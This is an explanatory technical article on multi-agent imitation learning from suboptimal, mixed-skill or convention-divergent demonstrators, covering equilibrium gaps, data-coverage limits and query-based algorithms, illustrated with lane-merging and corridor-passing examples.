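# Multi-agent imitation learning from suboptimal and mixed-skill demonstrators: what can and cannot be recovered

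## What does it mean to recover good joint behaviour from demonstrations?

Multi-agent imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which several interacting agents learn how to act from recordings of other agents acting together. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a simulated car, a robot or a player in a video game. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, trains agents by trial and error on a numerical reward that somebody has to write. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that writing a reward is difficult for one agent and harder for several, because the agents may not share the same reward.

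*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), defines the expert as one or more "proficient agents". Recordings of real groups usually include less skilled agents too. Traffic footage shows careful and careless drivers on the same road, and an archive of team games includes strong teams, weak teams and good players paired with weak partners. "Recover" has at least four reasonable meanings here, and we need to settle which one we mean before asking what a learner can recover from such recordings.

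### Two cars and one lane

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports an experiment in which pairs of people drove simulated cars on separate lanes that joined into one. The two participants could not see each other, and each controlled one car with a gas and a brake pedal. The starting positions and speeds guaranteed a crash if neither driver adjusted, and the experimenters told both that nobody had the right of way. When the starting conditions favoured neither car, the left and the right car went first almost equally often.

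A demonstration is a recording of one such trial, consisting of the sequence of situations and the actions both drivers took in each. It leaves out what the drivers cared about, such as how much they minded a second of delay compared with a near miss. It also leaves out what the driver who went first would have done if the other had refused to give way.

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov game, G = (S, A₁…Aₙ, P, r₁…rₙ, ν₀, γ). S is the set of states, here the positions and speeds of both cars. Aᵢ is the set of agent i's possible actions, here which pedal to press and how hard. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state given the current state and all agents' actions, rᵢ(s, a) is agent i's reward, ν₀ is the distribution of starting states, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agents interact through P and r, since each car's movement and each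 driver's reward depend on the other driver's actions too.

An individual policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability of each of agent i's actions in each state. A joint policy π(a | s) gives the probability of every combination of actions. If the agents choose independently, the joint policy is a product, π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s). Many useful joint policies are not products. For example, if a traffic light at the merge point gives green to one lane at random and red to the other, the joint policy assigns probability one half to "left goes, right waits" and one half to the reverse. Two drivers who each toss their own coin cannot reproduce this, because half the time they both go or both wait.

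A joint policy π has a state-action occupancy, ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which is the discounted share of time that the agents spend in state s taking the joint action a. Each agent i also has a value, Vᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)], which is its expected total discounted reward. This value equals the agent's average reward under ρ divided by 1 − γ, so two joint policies with the same occupancy give each agent the same value for any reward functions.

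For a single agent, the best policy is the one with the highest value. With several agents, the best choice for each depends on what the others do, so game theory looks for an equilibrium, where no agent has a reason to change its behaviour alone. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy, in which agents choose their actions independently, with Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. A correlated equilibrium drops the requirement of independence. A mediator, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent, and Vᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) ≤ Vᵢ(π) for every agent i and every rule φᵢ that replaces recommended actions with others. At a traffic light, a driver gains nothing by stopping on green or by driving into the other car on red. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of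 a navigation app that suggests routes to many drivers, each of whom may ignore it.

### Three families of methods

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. For each agent, it selects the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each player separately, so that each learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. Cloning needs no simulator, but it is prone to drift. In driving, for example, a small error brings a car a little closer to its neighbour than any demonstrator came, the policy has no data for that position, and the next error is larger. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on simulating traffic, names collisions and driving off the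 road as typical consequences.

Occupancy matching adjusts the joint policy until the agents visit states and take actions as often as the demonstrators did, which amounts to minimising some distance between ρ and the demonstrators' occupancy ρᴱ. The adversarial form measures that distance with a second network, the discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrators. The policy and discriminator train against each other on the objective min over π, max over D, of E_demonstrators[log D(s, a)] + E_learners[log(1 − D(s, a))]. The learners receive a reward such as −log(1 − D(s, a)), which grows as their behaviour becomes harder to tell from the recordings. They usually act in a simulator during training, so they experience the consequences of their own errors. With several agents, one discriminator can judge the whole group and give everyone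 the same reward, which doesn't identify whose actions earned it, or each agent can have its own discriminator, as in the method of Song and colleagues.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that explain the behaviour, meaning rewards under which the demonstrators' policy does at least as well as any other, and then trains agents on those rewards. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast between copying behaviour and inferring rewards as "how" against "why". A reward can carry over to a new road layout where copied pedal movements would make no sense. However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrators', so practical methods add a further criterion to choose among the candidates. With several agents, there is a second ambiguity. Even if the method has found the true rewards of the two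 merging drivers, "left goes first" and "right goes first" may both be equilibria under those rewards, and we cannot tell from the rewards alone which one the drivers were using.

The last two families overlap. Guo and colleagues class adversarial imitation as inverse reinforcement learning because the discriminator supplies a reward, while Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis class it as direct imitation. For the rest of the subject, the label matters less than whether a method fits the actions, the occupancy or the reward.

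### What the learner may ask, and what it may see

Viano and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the non-interactive setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset. In the interactive setting, it can ask the demonstrators during training what they would do in any state that comes up in play, such as when another car has just cut in with two metres to spare. The demonstrators can then describe behaviour in situations they never got into themselves. The word "interactive" sometimes also covers access to a simulator, but this is a separate matter, because a simulator shows where an action leads and not what a demonstrator would have done.

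Training and deployment can also differ in what each agent observes. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements. Under full centralisation, one controller sees everything and chooses every agent's actions, both in training and in deployment. Under full decentralisation, each agent learns and acts on its own information. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, training may use anything available, including the full state and the other agents' policies, but each trained agent must act on its own observations. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent i acts by aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | oᵢ), where oᵢ is its local observation. A "critic" network, used only in training, estimates Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), the value of the group's actions in the full state s. Amato notes that agents with a partial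 view generally do better if they also remember past observations.

The arrangement suits imitation because recordings often contain more than any participant saw. Researchers film traffic from helicopters and tall buildings, so the training data show both cars at once, whereas a lorry may block the view of a driver on the ramp. The arrangement also limits what the finished agents can do together, because agents that act separately without a common signal again make their random choices independently at the merge point.

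### Six ways for recordings to fall short

Suboptimal demonstrations are recordings of behaviour that scores below the best achievable on the intended objective. This definition covers problems that have little in common, and one dataset may contain several of them.

Demonstrators' mistakes can be random slips or errors that they all share. Random slips have no pattern, as when a driver brakes a moment too late on one run and a moment too early on the next. But if every driver in town slows almost to a standstill at the end of the ramp, the mistake appears in all the recordings, and collecting more of them makes it look like normal driving. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between random and structured suboptimality, for a single learner with many demonstrators. In their model, the recorded behaviour of demonstrator i is a mixture, ρᵢ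 = αᵢρ⁺ + (1 − αᵢ)ρ⁻, of a good component ρ⁺ and a bad component ρ⁻, where αᵢ is the demonstrator's unknown level of expertise. All demonstrators share the same ρ⁻, so the equation describes a common error that some people commit more often than others. It would describe random slips if ρ⁻ consisted of actions picked uniformly at random.

When *skill differs between teams*, some whole recordings are good and others are bad. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) studies this case for cooperative games, using a dataset that mixes expert and inferior team performances without labels. When *skill differs within a team*, the same recording contains both good and bad behaviour. For example, one driver anticipates a merge and leaves a gap, the other barges in, and the merge succeeds because of the first driver. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) starts from datasets that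 score only the group's result, such as the number of incidents among a set of vehicles. It is then necessary to work out how much each member contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. Sorting recordings into good and bad does not solve this problem, because a good recording can include a driver who should not be copied.

Demonstrators can follow *incompatible conventions* even when all of them are skilled. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention, such as driving on the right, as a set of policies in which any two earn a high return as partners, while incompatible policies earn a low one. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer, 2018) similarly describes a group's conventions as its choice of one equilibrium where the game allows several. At the merge, drivers in one town might let the car on the main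 road go first, while drivers in another might let the car on the ramp go first. Each convention works well in its own town, but a learner that draws on both towns may produce two drivers who each wait for the other or who both claim the gap.

Demonstrators with *different aims* disagree about what counts as good. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) considers two expert drivers, one who puts speed first and one who puts safety first. Both are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would improve on one objective without giving up some of another. A model trained on both learns to drive fast in some states and cautiously in others, and serves neither aim well. A Markov game already allows for conflicts of interest between agents by giving each its own reward, but here two people who filled the *same* role, the driver on the ramp, wanted different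 things from it. This also differs from a clash of conventions, because the disagreement would remain if the road were otherwise empty.

### Four targets

The least demanding target is to reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour in the situations where they were recorded. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives the usual measure for cloning, which averages the difference between an agent's learned action probabilities and the demonstrator's over the states the demonstrators visited, then takes the largest average across agents. This score does not directly measure how well the agents do once they drift out of those states. The distance between ρ and ρᴱ is a stricter measure of the same target because it takes into account what happens when the learned agents run.

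A second target is to *match the demonstrators' results*. The value gap, maxᵢ (Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π)), measures the most that any agent loses when everyone follows the learned policy π instead of the demonstrators' policy πᴱ. The behaviour may differ as long as no agent's value falls. For example, a car that slows early and gently can arrive at the same time as one that brakes late and hard, and if the reward depends only on delay and collisions, the gap is zero. When the demonstrators have mixed skill, however, matching their results may only mean matching their average.

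The third target, which arises only with several agents, is to *match the demonstrators' stability* when one agent deviates. The Nash gap, maxᵢ max over πᵢ′ of (Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)), is the most that any one agent could gain by abandoning the learned policy while the others keep to it. A Nash gap of zero means the learned policy is a Nash equilibrium. Tang and colleagues instead measure stability relative to the demonstrators, using the regret gap, which is the largest gain from deviating under the learned policy minus the largest gain under the demonstrators' policy. If the demonstrators played an equilibrium, the second term is zero and the two gaps are equal. If they did not, a regret gap of zero means only that an agent gains no more by deviating from the learned policy than from the demonstrators' policy, and that gain may be large.

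The last target is to *do better than the demonstrators*. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that imitation is not generally meant for this, although some methods attempt it by adding a correction to the copying. The learner then needs a reason to prefer one action to another besides how often the demonstrators took it, such as a score or an assumption about how the errors arose. It also matters whose results are supposed to improve. A cooperative team can be judged by its common reward, but in a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so both sides cannot improve on their recorded results at once.

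A stripped-down merge shows how a learner can reach the first two targets in full and miss the third. The car on the main road, M, is travelling at a steady speed, and the car on the ramp, R, chooses whether to yield or push in. If R yields, the episode ends. If R pushes in, the cars are side by side, and M chooses whether to hold its speed or brake. Ignore discounting and let the rewards be these:

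| What happens | Reward to M | Reward to R |
|---|---|---|
| R yields | 2 | 1 |
| R pushes in, M holds its speed | 1 | 0 |
| R pushes in, M brakes | 0 | 2 |

The demonstrators' policy is for R to yield and for M to hold its speed if R ever pushes in. This is a Nash equilibrium, since pushing in would lower R's reward from 1 to 0. R yields in every recording, so the cars are never side by side. Suppose a learner copies the recordings perfectly, but its version of M happens to brake in the side-by-side state, where it has no data. The learner's occupancy equals the demonstrators' exactly, so its value gap is zero. But R can now raise its reward from 1 to 2 by pushing in, so the Nash gap is 1. The regret gap is also 1, because the demonstrators' policy offered no gain from deviating. Tang and colleagues construct a longer game on the same principle.

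The fourth target cannot be met here if "better" refers to the pair, because yielding gives them 3 in total, more than either other outcome. R alone can do better than its demonstrator, but only by the deviation that leaves M with nothing.

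## What can be recovered even from perfect demonstrators?

When demonstrators make no mistakes, their joint policy is an equilibrium. With unlimited recordings of them, a learner can match their results but generally not their stability, which depends on what they would have done in situations that never came up. This limit holds even with perfect demonstrators, so it also applies to learning from mixed or mediocre ones.

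### Why a zero value gap is not enough

The value gap is calculated as if every agent follows the policy, while the regret gap accounts for what one agent could gain by deviating from it. The regret of a joint policy π is R(π) = maxᵢ max over φᵢ of (Vᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) − Vᵢ(π)), where φᵢ is again a rule by which agent i replaces its recommended actions. The regret gap is R(π) − R(πᴱ).

With a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are the same number. As Tang and colleagues show, a lone agent that may deviate freely can reach the best possible value V* from either policy, so R(π) − R(πᴱ) = (V* − V(π)) − (V* − V(πᴱ)) = V(πᴱ) − V(π). With several agents the cancellation fails, because what a deviating agent can reach depends on how the others respond. Its gain splits into three parts:

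Vᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) − Vᵢ(π) = [Vᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) − Vᵢ(φᵢ ∘ πᴱ)] + [Vᵢ(φᵢ ∘ πᴱ) − Vᵢ(πᴱ)] + [Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π)]

The last bracket is agent i's ordinary loss of value, which imitation can shrink. The middle bracket is the demonstrators' own incentive to deviate, which no learner can change. The first bracket is the difference between the value of deviating among the learned agents and the value of deviating among the demonstrators. It depends on states that the group enters only after a deviation, and demonstrators who never deviate provide no data from those states.

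Tang and colleagues construct a game in which this bracket grows with the length of the game. Two agents share one reward over H steps, and each can play a₁, a₂ or a₃. In the starting state s₀ the demonstrators both play a₁, which puts them on a path where every state gives a reward of 0. If agent 1 plays a₂ instead, the pair moves to state s₁. If agent 1 then plays a₂ again while agent 2 plays a₁, they enter a path with a total reward of H − 2. The demonstrators would both play a₃ in s₁, so neither agent can reach that path by deviating alone, and their policy is a correlated equilibrium with a regret of 0.

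The recordings never contain s₁, so a learner can copy them perfectly and still have both agents play a₁ there. Its occupancy equals the demonstrators', so its value gap is zero for any reward function. Yet agent 1 can switch to a₂ in both states and collect H − 2, which makes the regret gap 98 in a 100-step game.

This game proves that matching occupancy guarantees nothing about regret, but the deviation makes both agents better off because they share the reward. In the merge game, by contrast, car M loses when car R pushes in. The demonstrators' equilibrium in the shared-reward game is also poor, since it gives both agents zero reward when both could have received H − 2.

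### How much data would be enough?

One way out is to assume that the demonstrators visit every state at least occasionally. Let β be the smallest share of time that they spend in any state, and let e be the learner's average imitation error over the states they visited. Let u be a bound on how much a single step can change an agent's later reward, even after a deviation. It is large in games with crashes from which nobody recovers. Tang and colleagues then obtain these guarantees, up to constant factors:

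| Method | Value gap | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the joint policy | eH² | euH/β |
| Inverse reinforcement learning with a simulator | eH | euH/β |

The simulator improves only the guarantee on value, because it shows the learner's own errors but not how the demonstrators would have responded to a deviation.

The factor 1/β arises because a small average error can include large errors in rare states. If the cars are side by side in one recorded state out of a thousand, a policy can choose wrongly every time they are side by side and still have an average error of 0.1%. Tang and colleagues prove that neither method can avoid the factor and note that it can grow exponentially with the horizon.

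The MALICE algorithm reduces the regret gap to order euH by weighting the recorded states. For each possible deviation, it multiplies the cloning error in a state by how much more often the group would visit that state under the deviation than in the recordings. It then trains the learner to minimize the weighted error under the deviation that makes it largest. However, e now stands for this weighted error. A state that makes up a thousandth of the data can receive a weight of up to a thousand, so the learner's error estimate may depend on only a few recordings.

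Tang and colleagues do not work out how many recordings a given error requires. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, do so for behavioural cloning in two-player zero-sum games, and they drop the requirement that the experts visit every state. They add up the two players' possible gains from deviating instead of taking the larger. If the experts play a Nash equilibrium and the learner has N recordings, then with probability at least 1 − p,

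Nash gap ≤ C · 8/(1 − γ)² · √(|S| |A| log²(2|S|/p) / N)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. C is the concentrability coefficient. Write d(s | π₁, π₂) for the discounted share of time that two policies spend in state s, π₁* for player 1's best response to the learned player 2, and π₂* for player 2's best response to the learned player 1. Then

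C = maxₛ d(s | π₁*, π₂ᴱ) / d(s | π₁ᴱ, π₂ᴱ) + maxₛ d(s | π₁ᴱ, π₂*) / d(s | π₁ᴱ, π₂ᴱ)

with the largest value counting if there are several best responses. The ratios come from a mismatch in the proof. To see how far an opponent can exploit the learned player 2, the proof compares it with the expert player 2 while player 1 plays π₁*. What matters is how the two differ in the states that π₁* and π₂ᴱ visit together, but the recordings come from π₁ᴱ and π₂ᴱ. A coefficient a hundred times larger requires ten thousand times as many recordings for the same guarantee. If an exploiting opponent can reach a state that the experts never visited, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

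No other method that relies on a fixed dataset can avoid this. For any such method, Freihaut and colleagues construct a zero-sum game with an infinite coefficient in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning 1 on every step forever. This holds even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of where each action leads. Such knowledge would help in the game of Tang and colleagues, since the learner could steer back to states it has seen. The zero-sum game prevents this because each combination of actions in the crucial state leads to a different state.

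The same paper left a gap between necessary and sufficient conditions. It predicted that cloning would work well when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's, because a rational opponent would then never leave the recorded states. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows with a three-state example that this condition is not enough. In the first state, player 2 chooses between a state with zero payoff and a state where the two play a version of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If player 1 randomises correctly, player 2 loses 1 on average in Matching Pennies, so experts never choose it. A learner therefore never sees how player 1 should randomise there, and player 2 can enter that state and exploit the learner's errors.

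Freihaut and colleagues call such a deviation irrational because it would lose against the real experts. Similarly, in the merge game, pushing in loses against a car that holds its speed but succeeds against one that brakes. The data must therefore cover the best responses to *every* policy the learner might end up with, and the corresponding coefficient is C_max. Any method that uses a fixed dataset needs at least order C_max/ε² recordings for a Nash gap of ε. Cloning needs at most order C_max²/ε², so a more sophisticated algorithm can't improve the dependence on ε. If C_max is infinite, the gap in some H-step games stays at (H − 1)/60 or more.

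In practice, it is hard to tell which case applies. Freihaut and colleagues can calculate C_max for their three-state game but say that doing so is challenging even for a small grid world.

### Asking the demonstrators

A queryable expert removes the need for coverage, because the learner can create the missing situations and ask the expert about them. BLADES, the second algorithm of Tang and colleagues, lets each agent deviate in every possible way, asks the expert what it would recommend in the resulting states, and trains on the answers. Its regret gap is of order euH without any assumption about β. But both BLADES and MALICE go through all deviation rules one by one, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and two actions, each agent has 2²⁰ rules, more than a million.

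Later algorithms search for the deviations that matter. In each round of MAIL-BRO, from the first of the two papers by Freihaut and colleagues, an oracle supplies the opponent that best exploits the current policy. The learner plays against this opponent, asks the expert for an action in a state it reaches, and shifts its policy towards that action. The oracle is a limitation because finding a best response normally requires access to the rewards, which imitation learning is meant to avoid.

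MURMAIL, from the same paper, replaces the exploiting opponent with one trained by reinforcement learning to reach states where the learned action probabilities differ most from the expert's, measured by squared distance. The learner has no access to the expert's probabilities, but it can estimate the distance by sampling two independent expert actions in the same state and checking whether they match. However, the method requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each player in every round, with expert queries throughout.

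MAIL-WARM, from the second paper, moves the exploration to the start. One player follows the expert while the other, the explorer, learns to reach each state at each step of the game. The algorithm then picks explorers at random, records games between them and the expert, and clones the expert's replies. It repeats this with the roles swapped. The number of exploration problems no longer grows with the number of training rounds, which accounts for much of the saving:

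| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε | Factor when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings with finite C_max | C_max²/ε² | 4 |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert queries and a best-response oracle | 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
| MURMAIL | Expert queries | 1/ε⁸ | 256 |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert queries | 1/ε² | 4 |

No method can improve on 1/ε², even with queries. But the guarantee for MAIL-WARM also contains the factor H⁷|S|³|A|³. With 72 states and four actions, |S|³|A|³ alone is about 24 million, so the result describes how the need for data grows but is not a useful estimate of how much data is needed in practice.

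Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods in a grid world where two agents on a 3×3 board race to a corner and the winner takes a point from the loser. Cloning's Nash gap levelled off however many recordings it had. The gap kept falling with MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. Cloning did somewhat better when the recordings came from a mixture of several equilibria, which covers more of the board. In the earlier paper's experiments, cloning could also beat MURMAIL when cloning's coefficient was finite, so queries aren't always worthwhile. Querying human demonstrators could take a lot of effort, because they have to say what they would do in situations that an explorer reached by behaving strangely.

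### Two ways to need less coverage

Bergerault and colleagues show that, without queries, a learner recovers the experts' policy and has a Nash gap of zero if the experts visit every state and the learner matches their state-action occupancy exactly. Both conditions are necessary. If the experts don't visit every state, the argument of Tang and colleagues applies. If they do, but the learner matches only how often they visit each state, its actions can be badly wrong. In one three-state game with a shared reward, the experts both play a₁, spend a third of their time in each state, and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A learner whose second agent plays a₂ also spends a third of its time in each state, but it earns −1 per step.

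They also show that computing the lowest Nash gap compatible with a given occupancy error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, even if the rewards and transitions are known.

Their exception concerns dominant strategies. A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other agents do. When every expert plays one, errors in the other agents' policies do not change anyone's best response. The most an agent can earn by deviating is then what it would earn by acting like its expert, and for n agents

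Nash gap ≤ 2ne/(1 − γ)²

where e is the usual cloning error. For two agents with γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the bound is 4, against a largest possible gap of 20. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 400 and the largest possible gap is 200, so it carries no information until e falls below 0.005.

The exception also leaves out most situations where coordination matters. Whether R should push in at the merge depends on whether M will brake, so R has no dominant strategy. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term δ(e) to the numerator, which measures how far best responses can move when the other agents' policies shift by e. In some games this term is as large as possible for any positive error, because the decisive state lies at the end of a long chain and has little weight in the average. Bergerault and colleagues expect δ(e) to behave better in games that reward some randomness in the agents'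 choices, which smooths the best responses.

Generalising between similar states is the other way to reduce the coverage needed. The results above treat all states as unrelated, so a recording of a side-by-side merge at 61 km/h provides no information about one at 60. Viano and colleagues study linear Markov games, in which d features describe each state and action, and rewards and transitions are linear in those features when the other players follow the experts. Their coefficient depends on whether the recordings cover the directions of the features that an exploiting opponent brings about. It is never larger than C_max and can be finite when C_max is infinite.

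However, good features are hard to choose. If all states had identical features, the coefficient would be at its minimum of 1, but the features could not represent any interesting game. In the same grid world, cloning with either of two hand-made feature sets fitted the training data perfectly but left a large Nash gap. With features from a linear neural network, the gap fell to zero.

When no suitable features are available, Viano and colleagues return to queries. Their explorer targets state-action features that are rare in the data so far, and the number of queries grows with d⁴/ε² instead of with the number of states. A version with deep networks reduced the Nash gap in Tic-Tac-Toe, which cloning failed to do. Queries also helped a great deal in Connect4, which the first player can always win, but the learned first player was still very exploitable. It won 21% of games against an opponent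 trained to exploit it, while the cloned player won none. Against the easiest of five opponents that added noise to a perfect solver's play, the learned player won 97% of games and the cloned player won 54%.

### What a flawed demonstrator passes on

Tang and colleagues also cover demonstrators who do not play an exact equilibrium. If no agent can gain more than δ₁ by deviating from the demonstrators' policy, and the learner's regret gap is at most δ₂, then no agent can gain more than δ₁ + δ₂ by deviating from the learned policy. This follows from R(π) = R(πᴱ) + (R(π) − R(πᴱ)). More data and better algorithms can reduce δ₂ but not δ₁, which depends on the demonstrators' policy.

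In the merge game, R earns 1 by yielding. If it pushes in, it earns 0 when M holds its speed and 2 when M brakes. Suppose the demonstrators playing M would brake 60% of the time. Pushing in would then earn R an average of 1.2, so δ₁ is 0.2 even if every R in the recordings yields. A learner that reproduces both drivers perfectly, in all states, leaves R with the same incentive to push in. If the learner's M brakes 70% of the time, the regret gap adds another 0.2 and the total incentive is 0.4.

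The cloning bound of Freihaut and colleagues extends in the same way. Their proof inserts the experts' values between those of the learned policies, and one of the resulting terms disappears because the experts play an equilibrium. If the experts do not play an equilibrium, that term is at most their Nash gap, so the bound grows by that amount.

The theorem gives an upper limit, so a learner could in principle end up more stable than its demonstrators, but nothing in the recordings would lead it to. δ₁ also measures only one kind of flaw. The demonstrators in the game of Tang and colleagues have δ₁ = 0 and still earn nothing on a task worth H − 2. Similarly, a town where every driver stops at the end of the ramp may be in equilibrium, and a learner with a regret gap of zero could reproduce the queue.

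### Can bad recordings supply the missing coverage?

Imperfect demonstrators might fill the gaps that perfect ones leave by never deviating. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding suboptimal recordings to expert data, citing *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022). Cui and Du study learning from a fixed dataset that includes rewards, and prove that a learner can find a Nash equilibrium if the data cover that equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it, meaning every policy of one player against the equilibrium policy of the other. Data that meet this condition do not have to come from experts.

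They also prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough. In their example, player 1 wants a high payoff, player 2 wants a low one, and the data contain three of the four combinations of actions:

| | Player 2 plays b₁ | Player 2 plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays a₂ | not in the data | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the missing payoff is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. The data fit both games, and any answer leaves a gap of at least 0.25 in one of them.

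Bad play is informative here because the data includes rewards. A recording in which player 1 tries a₂ and does badly is evidence against a₂. Imitation data omits the payoffs, so the same recording shows only that someone played a₂, and cloning will copy it. In imitation, suboptimal data can therefore serve as coverage only if something other than rewards marks which actions to avoid.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces rewards with comparisons between pairs of recordings, labelled to show which recording was better for each agent. The labels are noisy, but a recording is more likely to be preferred the more its total reward for that agent exceeds the other's. Data that cover only the equilibrium are again insufficient, but covering all unilateral deviations is enough. In experiments on three simple simulated tasks and the cooking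 game Overcooked, adding "trivial trajectories" to expert recordings significantly improved performance. This makes sense, because comparing two nearly identical expert recordings gives little information about the reward.

Labels may also be wrong. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let an adversary alter a share c of the labelled pairs. With enough clean data, the remaining Nash gap is of order √c when the data cover only the equilibrium and its unilateral deviations, and close to order c when they cover everything. For c = 1%, that is 0.1 versus about 0.01, before constants. Both papers assume a separate judgement for every agent. A single judgement of the whole merge would be enough only if the two drivers shared a reward.

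A third kind of label identifies only who was skilled in each recording, without rewards or comparisons. MAIL-WARM and the algorithm of Viano and colleagues already use this information. Their explorers deliberately play badly, and the learner copies only the expert responding to them. An archive of mixed-skill play may happen to contain similar games, in which an expert responds to a weak player.

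Suppose R yields in 950 of 1,000 recorded merges, and in the other 50 an impatient R pushes in. In the first case, M was skilled in those 50 and held its speed. Cloning everyone without labels produces an R that pushes in 5% of the time and an M that holds its speed. R earns 0.95 and could earn 1 by always yielding, so the Nash gap is 0.05. From the 950 good merges alone, the learner would have to guess what M does when R pushes in, at the risk of a gap of 1. The bad recordings help here even without labels. With labels, the learner can copy R from the 950 and M from the 50, which brings the gap to zero.

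Now suppose M was unskilled and braked in those 50 merges. The cloned R earns 1.05 and could earn 2 by always pushing in, so the gap is 0.95. With labels, the learner would discard both drivers' data from these recordings and have no data on the side-by-side state. Without labels or rewards, it can distinguish the two archives only by what M did, not by their quality.

Relying on skill labels, even correct ones, also assumes that skilled people respond to a bad partner as their equilibrium policy prescribes. A good driver may instead recognise a reckless one and brake to be safe. The learner would then copy an M that gives way to anyone who pushes in, and the Nash gap would be 1 again even though the label was accurate.

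## What happens when teams that coordinate differently are pooled?

Skill labels do not help when every demonstrator is competent. Two groups of experts may each coordinate perfectly but follow incompatible conventions, and a learner trained on both can then fail in a way that does not appear in any of the demonstrations.

### Keeping left and keeping right

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and collide otherwise. Suppose half of the recorded pairs keep left and the other half keep right, so none collide. If p is a cloned agent's probability of keeping left, the average log-probability of its recorded actions is ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. Each agent therefore learns to pick a side at random, and without a shared signal the two agents collide half the time.

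If n agents each choose left or right independently with probability ½, they all choose the same side with probability 2 × (½)ⁿ = 2^(1−n), which is about 6% for five agents and 0.2% for ten. If a share q of the teams keeps left, two cloned agents clash with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.9 this is 18%, almost twice the 10% of teams that keep right. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) includes a game in which two agents score 1 for choosing the same direction and 0 otherwise. In one of its datasets, each agent goes right with probability 0.75, and the average score is 0.623, close to the expected 1 − 2(0.75)(0.25) = 0.625.

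More recordings would only give a more precise estimate of q. Better coverage wouldn't help either, because every recording already includes the state where the agents choose a side. The cloning guarantees for Nash equilibria do not apply, since they assume that the experts choose independently, and no product policy can reproduce a mixture of the two conventions. Mixing equilibria did no harm in the grid world of Freihaut and colleagues because that game is zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

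A pair that always kept left would never collide. But cloning ranks it below the pair that collides half the time, because always keeping left gives zero probability to every recording of a right-keeping team. Occupancy matching has a similar problem. If each discriminator receives only one agent's action, agents that choose at random score perfectly, because each keeps left exactly as often as in the recordings. A discriminator that receives both actions can detect a collision, but it also penalizes a pair that never keeps right. In this one-shot game the two penalties are equal, so the adversarial objective gives the same score to agents that choose at random and agents that always keep left.

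### Knowing the rewards does not settle the convention

In the direction game, a critic given both agents' actions easily learns the value of each combination, but the agents still have no way to choose between the two good ones.

The same difficulty appears in XOR games, where two agents succeed only by choosing different actions. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) shows that a model of the joint action recovers the two successful pairs, while separate policies spread probability almost evenly over all four combinations. In *AlberDICE* (2023), ICQ, a method that learns from recordings with rewards, settled on action pairs that never appeared in the data. The problem was worse when the data were diverse or the game had several best solutions.

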